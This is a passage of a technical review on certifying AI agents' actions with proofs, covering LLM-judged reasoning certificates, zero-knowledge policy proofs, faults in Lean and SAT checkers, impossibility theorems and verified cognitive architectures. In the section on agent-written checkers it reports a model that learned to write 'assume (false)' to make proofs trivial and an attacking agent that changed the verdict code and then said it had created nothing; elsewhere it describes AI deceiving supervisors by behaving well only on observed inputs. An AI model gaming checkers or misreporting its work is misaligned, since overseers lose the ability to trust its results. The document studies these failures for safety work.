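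Perrier tested the method on 199 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with three attempts per question. The most common answer among the attempts that passed the looser standard was correct for 69.8% of questions, compared with 19.6% for a baseline. The comparison favors the method because the baseline prompted GPT-5 for answers without working, so some of the gain may come from letting the model work through the problem. Under the stricter standard, accuracy was only 54.3% because many questions had no certified attempt.

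The certificates help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Of the 514 attempts that passed the stricter standard, 91.6% had the right answer, compared with 42.4% of those that failed. But 43 of the certified attempts were wrong, so the certificates are not sound proofs of the answers.

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, aim at the kind of mistake in the chair example, a premise that nobody stated. Their system, also called Theoria, rewrites an answer as a series of states. Each state lists what the reasoning has established so far and what it still has to find. Every step from one state to the next has a justification of one of three types: a fact given in the problem, a computation, or a citation of a known result. The central rule is

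$$\Delta(S_{i-1},S_i)\subseteq L(e_i),$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of all changes between two states and $L(e_i)$ is the set of changes that the justification $e_i$ allows. It isn't enough for the new state to be true. The justification has to account for everything in it that is new.

In the invoice example, the first state contains the 40 chairs, the price of 10 euros and an unknown amount. To reach 400 euros, the agent must assume that the list price applies, so it has to state this premise as a separate entry with a justification. A judge who looks up the contract will find the discount. If the agent leaves the entry out, the step to 400 euros contains a change that multiplication alone doesn't justify.

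Theoria uses language models as judges, with separate instructions for each type of justification. Another model reviews their objections and can dismiss them as pedantic if none is substantive. An accepted answer therefore comes with a record that people can inspect step by step, but not with a proof.

Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects. It certified 105 answers, and 96 of them (91.4%) matched the answer key. The model that supplied the answers was right on 83.8% of all the questions. But a much simpler method did equally well. When a language model rated its confidence in each answer as a whole, the 105 highest-rated answers included 97 or 98 correct ones, depending on the model.

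The detailed record helped more when Saldivar and Slivinski planted one error in each of 95 arguments and had GPT-5.5 look for it, either step by step or in the argument as a whole.

| Planted error | Arguments | Found step by step | Found in the whole argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
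| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Overall, the step-by-step judges found 94.7% of the errors and the other judges found 83.2%. The whole difference comes from hidden premises and invented citations, as Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted. Arithmetic errors are visible in either format, so listing every change doesn't make them more visible. The format also doesn't expose a misreading that affects every state from the beginning. If the system reads "at most 30 chairs" as "at least 30 chairs" and the judge of the first state misses it, all the later steps may still be correctly justified.

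### Proof of compliance and proof of computation

A drawback of a Lean proof about the payment is that the checker has to see the company's balance and its list of suppliers. Cryptography can hide them. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* proposes translating a policy into an expression that equals zero when the policy holds and is positive when it doesn't. An equation $t=t'$ becomes $(t-t')^2$, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Addition works because no term is negative, so a sum is zero only if every term is zero.

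Suppose the company approves only accounts 17 and 42, and let $r$ be the money left after the payment. The policy becomes

$$(p-17)^2(p-42)^2+(m+r-b)^2+N(r),$$

where $N(r)$ is 0 if $r$ is at least 0, and 1 otherwise. For a payment of 400 euros to account 17 from a balance of 1,000, setting $r=600$ makes every term zero. With account 18 the first term is $1^2\cdot 24^2=576$, so the payment fails. With an amount of 1,200, the middle term is zero only if $r=-200$, and then $N(r)$ is 1.

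The agent sends a short cryptographic proof that it has values for which the expression is zero, rather than the values themselves. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the private values. The bank would learn that the payment meets the policy without learning the balance.

Such a proof establishes that suitable values exist, so it matters which values the agent can choose. If the balance were entirely private, a dishonest agent could base the proof on a made-up balance of a million euros. The public part of the certificate therefore has to tie the proof to the real balance, for example through a sealed value that the bank has signed. A false proof also has a tiny probability of passing. The June 2026 paper leaves measuring the resources needed to produce such proofs to future work.

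Zero-knowledge virtual machines use similar cryptography to prove a different fact, that a particular program produced a particular output from its input. They run the program and issue the proof as a receipt. A receipt for the agent's own model would show that the approved model proposed the payment and that nobody altered the proposal afterwards. It would not show that the payment is allowed, because a model can run correctly even if it has been tricked or ignores the policy. But if the program is the policy check itself, a receipt for the result "allowed" does show that the payment meets the policy. Anyone who receives a cryptographic certificate therefore needs to know which program or condition it covers.

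## How far the checker can be trusted, and what it cannot certify

A company that pays an invoice because a checker accepted the agent's proof relies on more than the checker's small core. Every part in this table has to work:

| Part | What it has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Accept only genuine proofs | It skips a test, and an invalid proof gets through |
| Axioms | Be consistent and describe the system correctly | A false axiom sets the bank's fee at zero, so an unaffordable payment has a proof |
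| Parser | Read the claim and the proof as written | It misreads a number and checks a different claim |
| Compiler and runtime | Run the checker as its source code specifies | A memory fault changes the result |
| Hardware | Calculate and store correctly | A bit flips in the memory cell that holds the verdict |
| Specification | Mean what its readers think it means | It is true of every program, safe or not |

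Rerunning the check on another machine guards against most hardware faults, but the kernel, the parser and the runtime have all failed in documented cases in 2026.

### Faults in proof checkers

Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number $n$ with $3n+1$, you will eventually reach 1. Less than eight months before Lean accepted the disproof, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software development, partly because a checker makes it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof accepted.

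Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains the fault in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. For certain nested data types, the kernel dropped part of a definition before checking its type. A prover could put an ill-formed term there and obtain a proof of False, the proposition that has no genuine proof. Every proposition follows from False, so this could have "proved" that any program is safe.

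The disproof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel for Lean. Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated fault, and the proof exploited both faults. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's fault. The Lean developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a bug report. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped them search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, which found more mistakes. Nanoda caught all of these, and the developers have fixed them.

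Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels, and one command runs a proof through all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of these, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. Everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of False. This result depends on the official kernel, which checked the consistency proof, and on the consistency of set theory. A fault in Lean's compiler could also undermine it. The developers therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The Lean and Rust compilers are unlikely to have the same fault, so a user who runs both versions is well protected against compiler faults.

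An earlier runtime bug, in September, let Lean display check marks next to a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as Ilunga (2026) showed in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The proof exploited a mistake in a routine that extracts part of a text. The kernel was not at fault this time, and the developers have since fixed the routine.

Parsers can fail in equally small ways. A SAT solver determines whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true or false for each variable. If it can't, the solver can write a certificate for a program such as drat-trim to check. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found that drat-trim reads a number with a leading zero in base eight, so it takes −010 for −8. If a formula requires variable 8 to be true and variable 010 to be false, drat-trim treats these requirements as contradictory and accepts a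 one-line proof that the formula can't be satisfied, even though making variable 8 true and variable 10 false satisfies it.

A new solver called Sundance produced a valid proof of the wrong problem. Given a script that assumes $x=1$, withdraws this assumption and then assumes $x=2$, Sundance ignored the withdrawal and proved that the two assumptions contradict each other. Philipp's own verified checker accepted the proof because they do, even though the script never makes both assumptions at once. To avoid this, the checker itself has to derive the claim from the original input, as the code consumer did in Necula's proof-carrying code.

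Philipp found soundness faults in three proof checkers and five solvers, and reported most of them to the maintainers on 18 November 2026. Within three days, the maintainers had fixed both faults reported in the solver clasp and two of the three reported in the solver z3. The maintainers of drat-trim, a proof checker, had not yet replied.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

AI now writes proofs too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote a proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

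Formal verification of software used to take years of expert work, which made it impractical for most programs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and in the process found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

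The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running small test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 of these test programs. Each proof establishes that one program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so testing could not have shown this.

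The guarantee depends on a model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. It doesn't cover larger inputs or parts of a library that the test program never calls. It also doesn't rule out wrong results, and neither does the policy for Necula and Lee's packet filters.

### Language models as provers

Some true claims have no known short certificate, but a prover can still convince a checker of them by answering questions. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one produces the other, and that renaming is a certificate that they are isomorphic. To show that they are not, the prover can answer a challenge in which the checker secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its vertices and asks the prover which graph it picked.

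If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one the shuffled copy came from. If they are isomorphic, the copy gives no information about which graph it came from, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right 23 times in a row is $2^{-23}$, or about one in eight million. This kind of procedure is called an interactive proof. It is complete if some prover can convince the checker of every true claim with high probability, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one except with a small probability.

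Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, use this setting to test language-model agents as provers. Their Merlin-Bench has 100 tasks in 15 families, and its verifiers accept a false claim with probability at most $2^{-23}$. They tested ten models, and ran two of OpenAI's three times each. The table gives the average number of tasks each of these two solved.

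| Kind of proof | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certificate | 36 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Several rounds of questions | 40 | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| Lean, Dafny or DRAT (a format for SAT certificates) | 24 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| All | 100 | 62.0 | 41.3 |

Of the 40 tasks with several rounds, Sol failed eight and Terra failed seven despite having the right method. Many of the mistakes were in following the protocol or using tools. Advice such as keeping a record of the checker's messages raised Terra's score on these tasks from 9 to 14, and hints about how each problem was built raised it to 22. Tools mattered even more. On 18 of the certificate tasks, Sol solved 12 with tools and 2 without.

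Shu and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one weaker model had failed, so the scores don't measure how often agents can prove ordinary claims. Failing to prove a claim doesn't compromise safety, though.

### Checkers written by agents that nobody trusts

Training that rewards an agent for accepted proofs also rewards it for finding faults in the checker. Philipp cites a project in which a model learned to write "assume (false)" into its programs, which makes any claim about them trivially provable. In response, Philipp had AI agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, build a set of verified checkers on the assumption that any agent might be wrong or gaming its objective.

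The starting point was Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Verus turns each requirement into a question about whether a violation is possible and accepts the program if z3 answers "unsatisfiable" every time. Nobody can inspect that answer, so the agents extended z3 to write certificates. A small example of the underlying format has four requirements:

1. $x \vee y$
2. $x \vee \neg y$
3. $\neg x \vee y$
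4. $\neg x \vee \neg y$

The symbol $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". The certificate adds two lines. Line 5 is "$x$, from 1 and 2". If $x$ were false, requirement 1 would make $y$ true and requirement 2 would make it false, so $x$ must be true. Line 6 is "contradiction, from 5, 3 and 4". Since $x$ is true, requirement 3 makes $y$ true and requirement 4 makes it false. The checker never has to search, because each line lists the earlier lines it uses, in order.

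The agents worked under these rules:

- Agents write each specification in the proof assistant Isabelle. A person and several reviewing agents examine it, after which the software environment refuses changes by the agents that have to implement it.
- Agents write a slow reference checker in Isabelle and a fast one in Rust, each with its own soundness proof. For most formats, a false certificate would have to get past both.
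- A different agent repeats every test from a clean state, because an agent's report about its own work doesn't count.
- A "trust manifest" lists everything that the result still depends on.

The agents wrote almost 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, and no person reviewed the code or the proofs. People only have to review about 5,100 lines of specifications. The manifest also includes the Isabelle kernel, the compilers, the part of Verus that translates Rust, several parsers, the code that prints the verdict, and the tools that protect the specifications. The analysis does not cover attacks on the hardware or the operating system.

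The checkers certified all 3,726 answers that Verus needed from z3 for 20 Rust packages, so z3 is no longer part of the trusted base for these packages. Checking the answers took about as long as Verus took to verify the packages. Three of the packages were the fast checkers themselves. The other 17 were small examples, some of which an agent wrote to try out Verus's features, so the result doesn't show how much ordinary software the method would cover. For clingo, a solver that can search for attacks on security protocols, the two checkers accepted 15,662 of 15,693 results.

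Philipp also planted faults to see what would catch them. The checkers rejected every false certificate, but the tools around them had six gaps, which Philipp then closed. In an earlier test, the checker's two exits were swapped. The resulting program still passed verification, because the soundness proof didn't cover the last step, and it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. One agent told to attack the system changed the code that prints the verdict and reported that it had created nothing.

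Independent review was essential. One specification failed four of its six reviews, even though automatic validation had reported full success each time. But nearly all the reviewers were copies of the same model, so they may miss the same errors. Like Ammann, Philipp concludes that people should now focus on the specifications.

### Specifications that are true of everything

Lean's natural numbers are never negative, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose a programmer stores a company's balance $b$ as a natural number and requires $b-m\ge 0$ for every payment $m$. If the company pays 1,200 euros from a balance of 1,000, Lean computes the difference as 0, so the requirement holds. It holds for every payment by every program, and the proof takes one line.

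*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) presents a deliberately misleading formal version of Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the two primes to add up to the target, the formula requires their sum minus the target to be 0, using a subtraction that replaces negative results with 0. For a target of 20, the primes 3 and 3 qualify because $6-20$ counts as 0. The same pair works for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels that examined the proof correctly accepted it as a proof of that formula. In a separate audit of 999,998 even numbers, the pair had the right sum for only one.

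Contradictory assumptions have the same effect, for example when a tool model lists no possible outcomes. A simple precaution is to test the specification on a case that should fail, such as the payment of 1,200 euros.

Such precautions are not yet routine. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that AI-generated Lean code needs some tests before anyone can rely on it. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and in many cases nobody had run those tests systematically.

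Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examine the translation from ordinary language into Lean. They found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof could still be correct, but the fact that Lean accepts it is not evidence for the written argument. They also show that no program can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose in every case.

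For a safety certificate, only the formal claim has to match what people mean. Nobody has to rely on a prose version of the proof, so it needn't match the formal proof.

### Rice's and Gödel's theorems

Even with a flawless trusted base and the right specification, some safe systems have no certificate. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has that behaviour. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length.

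No program can always tell safe agents from unsafe ones. For any program $M$, we can build an agent that first runs $M$ and then, if $M$ finishes, sends all the company's money to a stranger. This agent is safe exactly when $M$ never finishes. A program that could always tell whether an agent is safe could therefore always tell whether a program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

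Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent theory that contains ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Every such theory has a sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. Gödel constructed one that is true exactly if the theory has no proof of it. If the theory proved this sentence, it could also prove that such a proof exists, and would contradict itself. The sentence therefore has no proof in the theory, which makes it true.

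Similarly, no sound checker can accept a certificate for every safe agent. If one could, a program could search through all possible certificates while also running the agent on more and more inputs to look for a violation. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the program could determine whether any given agent is safe, which Rice's theorem rules out.

### From the theorems to limits on AI

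Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, builds a broader argument on these theorems:

1. A general AI can compute anything that a computer can, so a theory that describes it must contain arithmetic.
2. Safety is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.
3. If the AI can receive unlimited inputs, Rice's and Gödel's theorems therefore apply.
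4. If one considers only finite machines, the guarantee still has to cover every possible finite configuration, because the AI may change its own.
5. Even for one finite machine, the check can be impossibly slow in the worst case.

The conclusion is that no method of verification can be sound, complete and fast, where "complete" means that it certifies every safe system.

Step 4 depends on a theorem about first-order logic, the standard logic of "for every" and "there exists". Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. Some of these sentences therefore have no certificate. If they all had one, a program could list them all by going through every possible text and printing the claims whose proofs the checker accepts. Gumbau Mezquita uses this result against a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to build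 AI only from finite machines that are certain to halt.

The theorem is correct, but step 4 requires more than most users need. A company wants a guarantee for the machines it owns, or for a family of machines that has a proof. Step 5 is also weaker than it looks, because Gumbau Mezquita assumes without proof that safety specifications for self-improving AI need an especially powerful logic. The resulting limit applies only to the hardest specifications in that logic, so a particular one may be much easier to check.

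### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also asks whether a safe system will remain safe after it modifies itself. Let $\Phi$ be a rule that turns each program into its next version, where the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour. Suppose $\Phi$ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and leaves at least one unsafe program unsafe. Then some programs keep their safety status under $\Phi$ and others don't, and whether a program does depends only on its behaviour. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether it keeps its safety status.

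Gumbau Mezquita infers from this that even when people know a system is safe now, no algorithm can tell whether its next version will be. An example from the same paper shows that this doesn't follow. In the example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and $\Phi$ produces a next version that answers at most the input 0. No algorithm can determine in general which programs keep their status, because that requires knowing which ones are safe to begin with. But the question is trivial for a program known to be safe, since the next version is always unsafe.

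The inference does hold for some other rules. Suppose a harmless program prints the text of a second program, and $\Phi$ replaces the first program with the second. We then can't conclude anything about the second program from knowing that the first is harmless, because the second could be any program.

Designers can, however, require a system to adopt a new version only with an accepted proof that this version is safe and follows the same rule. Every later version is then safe too, for the same reason that an invariant holds at every step of a program. The checker has to remain outside the system's control. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting $\Phi$ can avoid the theorem but rules out some self-improvement, and that the system would have to stop after each change and wait for the check. A system that relies on its successors' proofs is also limited by Löb's theorem, which is related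 to Gödel's.

The paper also argues that if a second AI supervises the first, something must check the second, and so on without end. This argument assumes that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises, because a weaker one would see only part of the system's behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita proves that a system can deceive any supervisor that judges it by finitely many observed inputs, by behaving well on exactly those inputs.

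This is a good argument against relying on tests, but it doesn't apply to a checker that reads a program and a proof about it, such as Necula and Lee's type checker, whose verdict covered every possible packet. We still have to ask who checks the checker, but the answer ends with assumptions that people can list. For con-leche, these include the official Lean kernel and set theory.

### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

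The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a text $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have a high one. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, derives a limit on verification from it. Let $x$ record one input to an AI, its output and the policy, and let $P(x)$ mean that the output complies with the policy. Hasan assumes that a substantial share of all texts comply, so some compliant texts have a very high complexity. The theorem is that for every sound theory there is a threshold beyond which it can't prove any statement of the form

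$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n.$$

Suppose it could, for some very large $n$. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and print the $x$ in it. The program needs only a fixed text and the number $n$, which takes 20 binary digits when $n$ is a million. For large $n$ the program is therefore much shorter than $n$ bits, which contradicts the proved statement that $x$ has no program that short.

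Hasan's theorem only rules out proving both that a case is compliant and that its complexity is above a given level. Hasan concludes more broadly that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above that level, but the difficulty is entirely in proving the complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a theory can't prove high complexity even without the policy. If the agent's payment of 400 euros carries a reference number of a million random digits, the record is extremely complex, but the proof that 400 is less than 1,000 is as short as before.

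If a program can check whether a single input and output comply with a policy, every compliant case has a proof, namely the record of that check. Minimum stopping distance, one of Hasan's examples, is such a policy. Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof to each output, but the checker for those proofs is also a fixed verifier. If Hasan's conclusion about fixed verifiers were right, it would apply to this checker too.

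### What it costs to refuse safe systems

The valid impossibility results all concern methods that must judge every system correctly. A sound checker may reject any number of safe systems, so designers only need to find one useful system that has a proof. In the same way, programmers already write loops that obviously finish, such as one that counts down from ten, even though no program can correctly decide for every program whether it finishes. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries are further evidence that useful code can have a proof, since developers wrote those libraries without planning to prove them safe.

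The reply correctly shows that the theorems don't rule out a useful system with a proof, but it doesn't show that one exists for a given specification. Many programs can be proved not to crash. But nobody has a specification for an agent that never gives harmful advice, so the search for a proof can't begin.

The checker will also refuse some actions that are both safe and valuable because their proofs are too long or don't exist. A refused payment is usually delayed, but a moving car would need a backup controller like the one in ARIA's original plan. When the search for a proof fails, developers don't learn whether the system is unsafe, the proof is hard to find, or no proof exists. They may have to give up a more capable design for one that is easier to prove safe, while competitors who skip the proof keep the more capable one.

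A sound checker can still be useless, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. Philipp points out that the theorem about the SAT checker would also permit one that rejects valid certificates on a hidden signal or secretly sends its input to someone else. To exclude such behavior, the specification would have to require more, for example that the checker accept every valid certificate.

If a useful agent has no proof, its developers can weaken the specification until the agent has one, for instance by no longer requiring a delivery note before a payment. The checker will accept the new proof, and only someone who compares the two specifications will notice the change.

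## Building certification into a cognitive architecture

A cognitive architecture is a fixed organisation of modules for perception, memory, planning and action that behave as one agent. In a warehouse robot, for example, a perception module turns camera images into statements such as "aisle 4 is empty", a memory stores them, a planner chooses a route, and a controller drives the motors. A designer can put a checker in three places. A checker between the planner and the motors can stop a bad plan before the robot moves. A checker at the interfaces between modules can limit the requests one module can send to another. If the robot can rewrite its own software, a checker can also examine each new version before the robot installs it.

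The gate for an AI agent's payments sat between the planner and the actuators and checked one action at a time. If a planner stores its beliefs and rules in machine-readable form, we can also prove in advance that a property holds for every decision it will make.

### Checking decisions against beliefs

Many robot planners follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. The program keeps a list of beliefs, a list of goals and a set of plans. Each plan specifies the event that triggers it, the beliefs that must be present, and the steps to take.

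Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, examined such programs with a model checker, a tool that goes through every state a system can reach and looks for a violation. Theirs, Agent Java PathFinder, runs the agent's actual program instead of a simplified copy. An ordinary safety claim has the form $\Box\neg\mathit{bad}$, where $\Box$ means "at every future moment". They proved claims of the form

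$$\Box\, \mathbf{B}\,\neg\mathit{bad},$$

where $\mathbf{B}$ means "the agent believes that". The change removes the need for a detailed world model. Whenever the agent reads its sensors, the tool tries every combination of readings on a chosen list, even absurd ones, such as a driver who brakes and accelerates at once.

One of their agents searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. They proved that if the agent never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares. To conclude that the robot really finds the person, they had to add three assumptions: the sensors detect a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, the robot is always where it believes it is, and the person doesn't move. An automatic prover derived the result from these.

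The largest tests concerned satellites that take up positions in a formation and switch fuel lines when a thruster breaks.

| What the agent will eventually believe | Thrusters that may break | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is holding its position, if planning and manoeuvres succeed | None | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, if repairs also succeed | One | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| It is holding its position, or a thruster is broken | Three | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
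| Four satellites have changed from a square to a line, if all of them respond | None | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The second claim became too large to check when all three thrusters could break. But the method found mistakes that simulation and tests had missed. For instance, the program had no plan for a thruster that broke again after a successful repair, so Dennis and colleagues added one.

Dennis and colleagues also showed how such a result can fit into a larger proof. Loos and colleagues had already proved that a car never hits the one in front if it accelerates only when the distance between them leaves room to stop. Dennis and colleagues proved that their cruise-control agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. Together the two proofs rule out a collision, as long as that belief is always correct.

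This kind of model checker gives a verdict but no certificate that a smaller program could check, so the whole tool belongs to the trusted base. Its advantage is that it examines the code that will run. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends BDI agents for this reason, and adds that checking beforehand doesn't slow the robot down. An agent can also run checks while it works. In *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016), the agent queries a probabilistic model of itself and its surroundings to compare the likely consequences of its options before choosing one.

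### A copilot written in Soar

Soar is one of the oldest cognitive architectures still in use. Its knowledge consists mostly of if-then rules. In each cycle, the rules whose conditions hold propose operators, and Soar selects and applies one. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) used Soar to build a copilot for an air taxi. The copilot compares three position sensors, warns the pilot if one seems unreliable, and suggests other landing sites when a landing fails, but the pilot makes all final decisions.

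They wrote a program that translates the rules into the language of nuXmv, a model checker, and then ran 50 queries, some of which needed up to 140 steps. They proved, for example, that the copilot doesn't switch to another sensor until the current one is faulty and the pilot agrees. They also had to supply a small world model of the aircraft, because without it nuXmv returned counterexamples in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle.

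The work exposed nine errors. In one, the rules covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, and the throttle could exceed its maximum. Another was in the translator. Soar doesn't declare variable types, so the translator had to infer them, and it declared some variables as whole numbers when the rules used them as decimals. As a result, properties that should have failed passed, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues noticed because the proofs succeeded immediately. Because a mistake in the translator can make every claim look true, the translator is part of the trusted base.

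Soar can also learn new rules from experience, but the translation leaves learning out. Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, want a single language that a compiler would translate into agents for Soar and its rival ACT-R, and into input for nuXmv. So far they have translated three toy models by hand, including one that eats when hungry and drinks when thirsty, and have not run the model checker on them. They too omitted Soar's learning, along with ACT-R's random memory retrieval, because neither fits easily into a simple state machine.

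### The Open Agency Architecture

The systems above began as ordinary agents, and verification came later. Dalrymple designed an architecture around proofs from the start. He published it in December 2022 under his online name, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, and later replaced it with the plan for ARIA's programme. It separates three activities that a single neural network would mix: learning about the world and about what people want, planning, and acting. The work would go roughly as follows:

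- AI "modellers" propose parts of a world model, and people review them as programmers review code.
- AI "elicitors" help people state their wishes in the model's terms. Some of them search for futures that satisfy the stated wishes but that people would hate.
- A learning system looks for policies, meaning rules for choosing actions, that do well in the model.
- A verified simulator searches for ways in which each policy could go wrong.
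- A bargaining procedure selects a policy, and representatives of the people affected decide whether to deploy it.
- The deployed policy makes broad decisions and delegates short tasks with time limits to other AI systems.

The world model is a set $M$ of probabilistic models instead of a single one, and a policy $\pi$ needs a proof that

$$\min_{m\in M} P_m(\text{safe}\mid \pi)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon.$$

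Suppose a delivery robot's plan fails only if there is ice on the ramp, and the experts can only say that the probability of ice is between 1% and 3%. If the permitted risk $\varepsilon$ is 2.5%, the plan fails the test, though it would have passed if the test used the midpoint of 2%.

AI would speed up the check without becoming part of the trusted base. The simulator divides all possible situations into regions and must check every region, while an AI model only suggests which one to examine or divide next. A bad suggestion slows the check but can't change the verdict.

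The design is a proposal, and davidad lists the hypotheses it depends on. People must be able to understand a world model that is accurate enough for the task, a limited set of readable conditions must be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and model checking must become feasible for powerful policies. He expected that if one of these proved false, people would notice before deployment and the plan would merely fail. That seems plausible for model checking, because a failed search for a proof is hard to overlook, but a world model that omits something important may pass every review.

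One commenter objected that finding a policy with such a proof "is essentially the task of building and aligning an AGI", and that a system able to find one would also be searching for holes in the theorem. davidad hoped to address this with a set of models in which at least one would predict the harm from any harmful trick, causing the proof to fail. The set must also be small enough that some useful policy passes. Both agreed that a small example of this balance should be possible, and davidad planned to demonstrate one.

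### Contracts and permissions between modules

A proof about a whole agent soon becomes too large, as the satellites showed. Designers can instead give each module a contract, which states what the module guarantees and what it assumes about the others. Dennis and colleagues did this with two rescue robots, one that searches and one that lifts rubble. With $\Diamond$ for "at some later moment", and simplified slightly, the contracts are

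$$\Box(\mathit{found}\Rightarrow\Diamond\,\mathit{sent}),\qquad \Box(\mathit{sent}\Rightarrow\Diamond\,\mathit{received}),\qquad \Box(\mathit{received}\Rightarrow\Diamond\,\mathit{freed}).$$

The searcher's contract and the lifter's were checked separately. If messages arrive, the two contracts together imply that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter will eventually believe that this person is free. If engineers replace the lifter, they only have to check the new one against the same contract.

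Bhattacharyya and colleagues also wrote a contract for the pilot, which requires a response to every sensor warning. A display can encourage this by disabling buttons that don't apply at the moment, but nobody can prove that a person will respond. They left late or missing responses to future work.

Contracts describe what modules do. *Cognito*, a proposed architecture for general AI, concentrates on what they are allowed to do. It has a fast neural part, a slow symbolic part and a controller that manages both. An agent's identity and permissions would be part of its type. The warehouse robot's function for opening doors, for instance, could have the type

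$$\mathrm{open}:\ (a:\mathrm{Agent})\to \mathrm{MayOpen}(a)\to \mathrm{Door}\to \mathrm{Action}.$$

A module that calls this function has to supply a permit, a value of type $\mathrm{MayOpen}(a)$ for its own identity $a$. If the planner has a permit and the module that chats with visitors doesn't, the program won't compile if the chat module tries to open a door. The proposal uses quantitative type theory, in which a type also records how often a program may use a value, so a permit could be valid for exactly one door. Some permissions depend on circumstances, such as whether anyone is standing behind the door, and a second layer would check these at run time.

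The stated aim is to build AI systems that are "aligned by construction". Types of this kind can show that only authorised modules open doors, but not that opening a particular door is a good idea.

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) presents machine-checked proofs and running software. In McCann's workflow system, Mashin, a program can't affect anything directly and can only issue directives. There are 14 kinds, including calls to a language model and web requests. A wrapper runs four checks before it carries out a directive and takes three further steps afterwards, including writing a log entry. McCann's central theorem, proved in Rocq, is that every program run inside the wrapper satisfies a property called gov_safe.

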